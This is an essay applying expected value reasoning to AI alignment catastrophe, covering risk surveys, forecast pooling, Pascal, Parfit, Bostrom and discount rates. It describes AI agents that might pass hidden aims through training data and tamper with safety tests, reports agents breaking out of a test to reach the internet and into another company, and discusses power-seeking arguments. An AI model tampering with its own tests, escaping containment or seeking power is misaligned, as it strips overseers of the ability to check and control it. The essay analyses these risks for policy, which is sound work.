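# Expected value reasoning about AI alignment failure: small probabilities, near-zero discounting and policy

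## What does it mean to judge alignment failure by its expected loss?

Expected value reasoning is a method for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Someone who uses it multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers apply it to the danger that AI systems which do not do what people intend could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control over AI as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and notes that experts disagree about both. That description is not enough to decide whether a government should spend a million dollars or a hundred billion on the risk, and the method is attractive because multiplying a probability by a loss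 at least gives a number to compare with the cost.

### Alignment failure and existential catastrophe

An alignment failure happens when an advanced AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Researchers have observed small failures in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach the spot rather than collect the coin, since the two goals had always coincided in training. In the debate about catastrophic risk, the term refers to failures of this general kind that have catastrophic results.

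An alignment failure could become catastrophic through AI companies' own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies are passing the work of building new AI systems to AI agents. At Anthropic, the company's own model, Claude, now writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Suppose one of these agents has an unintended aim that no test has exposed, and its work includes preparing training data for the next model and running that model's safety tests. It could pass on its aim through the data and tamper with the tests. The next model would then be more capable, have the same fault, and go on to build its own successor. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

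Nothing in the story requires the system to hate anyone. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out, more resources and continued operation can help a system with its task whatever the task is, so a system may act to secure them without valuing them for their own sake. (They add that not every capable system must do so.)

The disaster at the end of such a story is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "existential" to risks that are global in reach and terminal in outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, perhaps in comfort, but with no real influence over civilisation's direction and no way of regaining it. A disaster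 that kills billions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild is not an existential catastrophe.

For a misaligned agent to cause an outcome of that size, the harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, the damage has to reach the scale of a whole civilisation, and recovery has to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. The incidents that Pistillo and colleagues cite, in which misaligned agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies, provide some evidence about the beginning of this sequence but hardly any about its end. Opinions differ even about the beginning. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several published accounts, including one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who holds that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI probably leads to loss of control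 unless developers take specific countermeasures. Even if the first step is likely, the catastrophe can still be unlikely. If the alignment failure and the four later steps each had a 40% chance, given that every earlier step had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 1%.

### Expected loss, and what a policy is worth

Home insurance is a small-scale example of the method. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down in any given year. The owner's expected loss from fire is 1/1,000 × $300,000, or $300 a year. In any one year she will lose either nothing or the whole house, and $300 is the average loss across many such houses. If an insurer charges her $400 a year, she pays $100 more than her expected loss.

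She may be right to pay it anyway. Economics Help's *Expected Utility Theory* gives the usual explanation, that money matters less to people the more of it they have, so a ruinous loss hurts out of proportion to its size in dollars. She should therefore average how much each outcome matters, which economists and philosophers call its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. "Expected value" is the more general name for the same average.

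A sprinkler is a better model for AI policy than insurance because it reduces the chance that the house burns down. Insurance doesn't change the chance of a fire and only compensates the owner afterwards, and after an extinction nobody could pay out or collect. If a sprinkler halves the chance that the house burns down, it lowers the expected loss by $150 a year, and on the money alone it is worth having if it costs less than that.

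The fire risk and the sprinkler call for different formulas. For the risk itself:

Expected loss = p × V

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe and V is the average loss if it happens. For something that one might do about the risk:

Value of a policy = (change in p) × V − cost

where the change in p is the amount by which the policy lowers the probability. People slide from one formula to the other quite easily, and the slide matters. An enormous expected loss does not show that any particular policy is worth its cost, because the policy might barely move p. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would carry a huge expected loss, and every dollar spent on deflecting it would be a waste.

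For a worked example, V can be measured in world-years, where one world-year is a year of life for a population the size of today's, or about 8 billion life-years. If p is 1% and a policy cuts this risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, the absolute change in p is 0.1 percentage point, or 0.001. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates. The formula needs the absolute change, but "reducing a risk by 20%" can mean either a relative or an absolute reduction, as the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) explains in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. A relative reduction of 20% takes a risk from 10% to 8%, while an absolute reduction of 20% takes a risk from 30% to 10%. Reading "0.1 percentage point" as a relative cut of 0.1% would make the policy look a hundred times less useful than it is.

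The policy's cost also has to be measured in world-years, as the good that the same money and effort would have done for people if spent on something else. Suppose that cost is 0.1 world-years, equivalent to about five weeks of life for everyone alive.

| | V = 33 world-years | V = 1,000 world-years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (1% × V) | 0.33 | 10 |
| Benefit of the policy (0.1 percentage point × V) | 0.033 | 1 |
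| Benefit minus a cost of 0.1 | −0.067 | +0.9 |

If V is 33, the policy brings about 264 million life-years in expectation, or 12 days for each person alive, which is less than it costs. If V is 1,000, it brings 8 billion life-years, or a year each, which is ten times its cost. Both columns use the same probability. Raising V from 33 to 1,000 increases the benefit as much as raising p from 1% to about 30% would, if the policy still cut the risk by a tenth. Two people who agree on p, which arguments about AI risk tend to focus on, can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the policy if they use different values of V.

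The gap between 33 and 1,000 can come entirely from discounting, without any disagreement about how long humanity will last. Discounting means counting a later benefit or harm for less than the same one now, by a fixed percentage a year called the discount rate. A benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of its present value at 3% a year, and about nine tenths at 0.1%. "Near zero" means a rate of about 0.1% a year or less, applied to people's welfare and not to sums of money. If humanity would otherwise carry on indefinitely, at its present size and with lives about as good as today's, the whole future comes to roughly 33 world-years at 3% and roughly 1,000 at 0.1%.

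### From Pascal to Bostrom

This kind of argument is much older than AI. In the *Pensées*, published in 1670, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person unsure whether God exists should bet on it, because the reward if God exists is infinite and the stake is finite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinity, so the bet on God has a higher expected value than any alternative with only finite stakes. Pascal also had a rule for ordinary gambles, from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* derive the fair price of a bet as the probability of winning times the prize, or p × V.

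Later writers carried the infinite version over to technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* mentions Anthony Kenny's suggestion, from 1985, that nuclear Armageddon has negative infinite utility. It also describes an earlier argument for a total ban on recombinant DNA research, on the ground that such research might produce a bacterium against which people have no defence. The proponent thought the "smallest possibility" of this was enough. An infinite loss makes estimating p pointless, which some may find convenient, but it also ruins the method as a guide to policy. If V is infinite, a programme that removes half the risk and one that removes a billionth of it both come out infinitely valuable, and the formula can no longer rank them. The modern argument about extinction therefore works with losses that are finite and very large. (Whether that escapes the difficulty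 is another matter; the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging turns on a prize that is merely enormous.)

The case for a very large V owes most to a page near the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater".

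Judged by deaths alone, most people are right that going from peace to a war that kills 99% of humanity is worse than going from that war to extinction. With today's population, the war would kill more than 7.9 billion people, and killing the survivors would add another 80 million. Parfit instead considered how much of human history would be lost. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if the last 1% died, humanity would lose nearly all of its possible history. He expected classical utilitarians to agree because of the happiness that extinction would prevent. He also expected agreement from people who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and moral progress, since the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead.

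Everyone in this dispute ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but they disagree about the size of the gaps between them, and expected value depends on those gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 4 and leaving it 4.4. Similarly, agreeing that extinction would be the worst outcome settles very little about how much preventing it is worth.

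Parfit seems to have predicted the majority view correctly, since the Prindle Institute (2022) reports a study in which people answered his question as he expected. Warren (2019), in *We’re not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, written for the British Psychological Society, attributes their answer to a reliance on gut feeling. That explanation assumes that Parfit's own answer is the considered one, but not every philosopher accepts his answer. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position on which extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, because what matters is doing the best one can for each person who does or ever will exist. Someone who holds this position could still consider an AI catastrophe horrific for the people alive at the time. But most of those people would lose only decades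 of life, so V would be tens of world-years, not thousands.

Parfit did not estimate the value of a small reduction in the risk, but Bostrom (2013) did in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, using assumptions he regarded as conservative. If humanity never leaves the Earth and keeps a population of one billion for another billion years, there will be 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^-8, is therefore worth 10^8 (a hundred million) lives in expectation.

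Without discounting, Bostrom's future has a V of about 125 million world-years. The tiny reduction in risk he considers is then worth about 1.25 world-years. That is slightly more than the benefit of the example policy with V at 1,000, although the example policy cuts the risk by 100,000 times as much. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's reduction has to hold over the whole billion years, which makes it far larger than it sounds. Even so, the calculation became a standard argument for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral consideration today, or the dominant one.

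Whether any of this justifies a given AI policy depends on three things. The first is how likely a catastrophic alignment failure is, and how far the policy can change that. The second is how much the world would lose, which depends on the discount rate, whose lives count, and how long humanity would otherwise have survived. The third is whether multiplying the probability by the loss is the right rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, treats expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison with one another, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. At least two of these apply to Bostrom's calculation, which multiplies 10^16 lives by a probability on the order of 10^-8.

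## How likely is alignment failure, and how should so uncertain a probability be used?

Every published value of p is somebody's judgement, because nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, as an insurer does to get its one in 1,000 for a house fire. The values range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

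### What researchers and forecasters expect

The newest large survey is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

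AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humankind. This wording is from the 2023 round, as reprinted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The researchers' median answer was 10% and their mean was 18.3%. That paper finds that language models also give about 10% when asked the same question, but they may only be repeating published surveys. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with little to go on.

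*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part and the median was 5%. The median's doubling in a year, from 5% to 10%, could have come from only a few people changing their minds, because people answer such questions in round numbers. The mean rose much less, from about 16% to 18%.

The 2023 answers are also inconsistent across versions of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four versions, three with a median of 5% and one with a median of 10%. The 10% version was about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, which cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the different versions, so no individual need have contradicted himself, but the respondents were clearly not deriving their answers from a worked-out model. The 2024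 round has a larger discrepancy of this kind. Respondents put the 50% date at 2042 when asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but at 2098 when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation.

Critics add that the survey leads its respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Portfolio mentions a different study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern. The two findings are compatible, since a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. The survey could also be biased in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less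 at the venues from which it drew its names.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, asks smaller groups about more precisely defined events. Its panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

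A disaster on that scale would kill more than 800 million people but need not be an existential catastrophe. Participants in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast both the risk of such a disaster and the risk of extinction. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.4%. Both groups thus considered extinction four to six times less likely than the smaller disaster. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of roughly 2%, and the risk of permanent disempowerment without mass death would be additional.

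Some surveys set the threshold for catastrophe so low that their results are almost no help in estimating p. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

The highest estimates come from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and others then published their own estimates. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks it is about 50%, and defends that figure at more length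 in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10% within a decade a not unreasonable estimate, but also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without defining the phrase.

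These people chose to speak, so their estimates can't be taken to represent their colleagues' views. Williams's estimate also depends on a stated condition, while most of the other forecasters left their assumptions about this vague. A forecast with no stated condition already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments and companies will do, so a low forecast from someone who expects strict regulation is not an argument against regulating.

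### Multiplying the steps

Neither the surveys nor most of the individual statements isolate misalignment, because "AI causing extinction" also covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. The best-known estimate for misalignment alone comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) he broke the catastrophe into six steps, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

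1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity (40%).
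6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Breaking the event into steps lets critics identify the step they reject, but it doesn't make the answer precise. Adding ten percentage points to every step (capped at 100%) raises the product to 13%, and subtracting ten lowers it to under 2%. The list also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of the six steps.

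Thorstad (2026) argues against steps 3 and 4 in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Both steps rest on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts this claim but denies that agents will therefore pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, because an agent usually cares about several things at once. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it. An AI system would accept the end of human control to get what it wanted only if it were almost wholly indifferent to the consequences.

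Supporters of the argument reply with cases of training gone wrong. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts such cases but thinks they depend on very simple systems, whereas modern language models understand what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

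The GPT-4o test is weak evidence, because a model's description of what it would do may not match what it does when it has tools and a task to finish. Thorstad's logical point is stronger. Proving that power is useful does not prove that anyone will seize it at all costs, and much of the literature does move too quickly from the first claim to the second. But Thorstad attacks the claim that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would *likely* seek catastrophic amounts of power, while a p of 1% requires only a small chance that some deployed system would do so and succeed. Suppose a reader finds Thorstad persuasive and cuts step 3 from 40% to 10% and step 4 from 65% to 30%. Carlsmith's product falls to 0.6%, about a ninth of what it was. That would still justify the earlier example policy if V is 1,000, but not if V is 33.

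| Estimate | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in Portfolio | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI in any way | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of people, directly from AI | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
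| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median about 0.4% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5% |
| Hubinger, in Nautilus | Death of all humans from AI | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Only Carlsmith's row describes the right event for calculating the expected loss from alignment failure. The AI Impacts figure is too broad because it includes misuse. The tournament figures also include misuse, and they leave out disempowerment, which should be counted.

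### Why the mean counts

Someone who has looked at all this may still not have a single p in mind. Suppose she is 90% confident that the worriers are wrong and p is 0.1%, but gives 10% credence to a much darker view on which p is 30%. Her median value for p is 0.1%. Her mean is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.09%

and the mean is what belongs in the formula for expected loss. To see why, let V be 1,000 world-years. If the optimistic view is right the expected loss is 1 world-year, and if the dark view is right it is 300. Weighting these by her credence in each gives 30.9, which is the mean of p times V. Had she used the median, she would have got 1, and thrown away the case that accounts for 97% of the expected loss.

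The value of a policy depends on the mean *change* it makes in p, so the 30% adds nothing to the case for a programme that would help only if the optimistic view were right.

The same reasoning favours the survey's mean of 18% over its median of 10%, but only if the reader treats every respondent as equally likely to be right, which is a strong assumption. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question, 49% of the researchers gave less than 10%, so they contributed at most 4.9 points to the mean of 18.2%. More than 13 points came from the other 51%, some of whom answered at or near 100%. A reader who suspects that the highest answers reflect alarm more than calculation should give them less weight. Switching to the median is a poor way to do this, because the median would be the same whether those respondents had said 11% or 100%.

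### Pooling forecasts that disagree

Equal weighting is one way to pool forecasts, but many forecasters prefer to work with odds. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and 30% is odds of 3 to 7. To pool the two, they multiply the odds and take the square root (with three forecasts, the cube root, and so on), then convert the result back to a probability.

If a sceptic puts the probability of alignment failure at 0.1% and a worrier puts it at 30%, the average of their probabilities is about 15%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 2%. The choice of method alone would therefore decide many policies.

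The average of the probabilities is more sensitive to high estimates, and the odds method to low ones. If the sceptic moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average stays at 15%, but the odds method's result drops from 2% to 0.2%. If the worrier moves from 30% to 60%, the average doubles to 30%, while the odds method's result rises only to about 4%. A single forecast of zero reduces the odds method's result to zero, whatever the other forecasters say.

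The appropriate method depends on what the forecasters disagree about. The odds method makes sense when a very low forecast reflects knowledge the others lack, as when only one of two doctors has seen the scan. If the forecasters have read the same papers but hold rival theories, and an outsider cannot tell whose theory is right, she is in the position of the person with 90% and 10% credence. She should then average the probabilities, weighted by how much she trusts each forecaster.

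The AI debate looks more like a clash of theories. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, they found that the two sides rarely disagree about present facts and mostly disagree about forecasts and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree about the current technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. An average of the probabilities therefore seems the better default here, though whoever gives the highest number has a lot of influence on the result.

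### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes a person has what looks like a conclusive argument that a risk is negligible. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), asked what such an argument is worth once the chance of a mistake in it is taken into account. They had in mind the safety reports on particle colliders, in which physicists argued that the machines could not destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

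P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument, if sound, implies that the risk of alignment failure is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the one in a billion. The total risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the argument's figure. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total. Reducing the total substantially would require a lower chance of error or a lower risk if the argument is flawed.

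Most arguments have a greater than 1 in 1,000 chance of error. In 1954 American physicists, including some of the most capable people in the field, expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert.

The weak point in the formula is the risk if the argument fails, because the 1% is an assumption. For a bizarre hazard that no one has any positive reason to expect, that risk might be as low as the original figure. A negligible value is harder to defend for AI, because many informed people put the risk at several per cent. If an engineer claimed to have proved that a new system had a one in a billion chance of escaping control, it would be sensible to ask how often such proofs are mistaken and how dangerous the system would be without one.

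The correction also applies to arguments for a high probability, but it changes their estimates by a much smaller factor. Suppose an argument puts p at 50% and has an even chance of being sound, and that we would estimate p at 1% if it were unsound. The corrected figure is 25.5%, about half the original. The same doubt about an argument for a tiny probability can multiply that probability thousands of times over.

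### Shrinking a surprising estimate

Holden Karnofsky pressed in the opposite direction in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), which he wrote as a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. If a rough calculation shows that some project is vastly better than anything else one knows of, the likeliest explanation is an error in the calculation. He proposed to combine the estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such a project before doing the calculation. If both the prior and the error follow the familiar bell curve, the adjusted value is

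m + w × (x − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the prior average, x the new estimate, s the standard deviation of the prior, and e the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. A noisy estimate has a large e and therefore a small w, so it hardly moves the prior.

The example policy was worth ten times its cost when V was 1,000. Suppose that projects of this kind are worth their cost on average, so m is 1, with a spread of 3, and that the estimate of 10 has an error of 9. Then w is 9/90, or 0.1, and the adjusted value is 1.9 times the cost. If an advocate instead uses a much larger V and estimates a value of 1,000 times the cost, with an error of 900, the adjusted value is 1.01 times the cost. The larger estimate has a lower adjusted value because its error is also much larger.

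The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named a related problem the optimizer's curse. If ten programmes are each worth 1, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will on average be about 2.5. Whoever picks the programme with the highest estimate has probably picked one that was overestimated, and will be disappointed even though no single estimate was biased. Someone who compares dozens of possible causes of extinction and prioritises the one with the largest estimated expected loss runs the same risk.

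Karnofsky is surely right that a rough estimate should not be taken at face value, but how far to shrink it depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a bell curve with an average of 1 and a spread of 3, a project worth 1,000 times its cost is practically impossible. Yet a few projects often do far more good than the rest, as the eradication of smallpox did. A prior defined in multiples allows for this. Suppose projects typically vary by a factor of about 3 around 1, and estimates are typically off by a factor of 10. The estimates of 10 and 1,000 then shrink severely, to medians of about 1.6 and 4, but the higher estimate stays higher.

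People also disagree about which prior to use for AI. Some start from the fact that no technology has yet wiped out humanity, while others expect little guidance from that record because nobody has yet built anything more capable than people. Karnofsky later led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as it made AI risk a priority, which suggests that the adjustment does not settle the matter against AI risk.

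### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of the only three ways they see to estimate a probability is reliable for AI catastrophe. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's orbit, but no such theory of AI catastrophe exists. The third is subjective judgement, which in their view presents a feeling as a number. They also argue that a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine, and should not restrict what people do based on someone's guess.

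Their point about track records is hard to answer. Forecasters earn trust by being right about many events, but human extinction can happen only once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting it. A forecaster who says 1% and another who says 0.01% will look equally good as long as nothing happens, although one of them may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Skill at other questions may not carry over. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave only about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Their low figure for extinction might still be right, but it rests partly on expectations about AI progress that proved too low.

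Defenders of numerical estimates answer that a policy decision can imply a judgement about p even if nobody estimates it. The example policy gives up 0.1 world-years and cuts the risk by a tenth. If V is 1,000, its expected benefit exceeds that loss whenever p is above 0.1%, so an official who accepts the other figures and rejects the policy is acting as if p were below 0.1%. This is correct, but a refusal by itself reveals only a judgement about the product of p, the policy's effect and V, not about p alone. She might think that p is 5% and that the policy would not work, or that her office should not be the one to impose it. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki do not commit themselves to any particular p when they decline to give a probability of extinction and instead study which safeguards would interrupt each route to it.

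How much the uncertainty matters also depends on how close a decision is to its break-even point. Every estimate in the table is above the cheap policy's break-even point of 0.1%, so a reader who accepts the other figures can approve that policy without knowing which estimate is best. A more drastic policy that also cut the risk by a tenth but cost 10 world-years would break even at a p of 10%. Some estimates are above 10% and others below, so changing the wording of the question or the pooling method could change whether the policy seems worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong in that case. It is much weaker against measures that would be worthwhile at any p within the range of informed opinion, and they too favour policies that do not depend on getting the probability right.

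### Evidence from 2026

Most of the year's new evidence has pushed estimates up, though nobody has measured by how much. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers soon reported similar incidents.

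The summer's incidents bear directly on Thorstad's claim that dramatic misbehaviour belongs to simple systems, since the models involved were among the most capable in existence. They bear much less on the later steps. In the earlier illustration, an alignment failure and four further steps each had a 40% chance, for a combined probability of about 1%. If the incidents had made the first step certain and left the other four unchanged, that probability would have risen to 2.6%. It would be much higher only if the incidents also showed that people are bad at stopping such agents or at recovering from what they do.

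A second kind of evidence concerns the speed of AI development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a 5 November report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Several prominent researchers reacted with alarm. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic had redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, and Cotra called for far more and better evidence.

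The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios show roughly how much such news should change an estimate. The panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted those figures and thought rapid progress had a 25% chance would put the overall risk at 4%. If the METR report persuaded her that the chance of rapid progress was 75%, her estimate would rise to 8%. That is a large change for one report, but many forecasters' estimates were already in that range.

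Other developments may lower p. Several members of the panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and the summer's incidents may have begun to have that effect. By September, Insider.gr reports, OpenAI's chief executive had told his staff that he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's had publicly called for a slower pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In December 2024, only 34% of AI Impacts' respondents had said that a slower pace would make them most optimistic, but the two questions are too different for a direct comparison. If researchers' belief that p is high leads to effective precautions, p will fall as a result.

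Both large sets of probabilities predate all this. AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident. Asking the same people again would show how much informed opinion has changed, but their answers might be no closer together. Irving, who estimates 50%, wrote that he does not expect his estimate to go below 10% or above 90% before humanity has either come through or failed to.

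## How much does the discount rate change the result?

The example policy in the opening section was worth a third of its cost at a discount rate of 3%, but ten times its cost at 0.1%. A short formula shows why the difference is so large.

### The future as a perpetual income

Suppose that humanity would otherwise last indefinitely, and that every year of its existence is worth the same amount, v. If the discount rate is ρ, next year's value counts today as v/(1 + ρ), the following year's as v/(1 + ρ)², and so on. The terms shrink quickly enough for the endless series to have a finite sum:

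V = v/(1 + ρ) + v/(1 + ρ)² + v/(1 + ρ)³ + … = v/ρ

Finance uses the same formula to value an income that never ends. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a US government guide to adding up the costs of regulation, gives the example of a $200 million savings account that pays 7% interest. The account yields $14 million a year forever, so at a 7% discount rate that income is worth $200 million now. The expected loss from a catastrophe with probability p is therefore pv/ρ. The table sets v at one world-year.

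| Discount rate on welfare | Value of the future (world-years) | Expected loss if p is 1% | Half of the value falls within | Probability as bad as losing one world-year for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 0.33 | 23 years | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 690 years | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 | 6,900 years | 0.01% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 690,000 years | One in a million |

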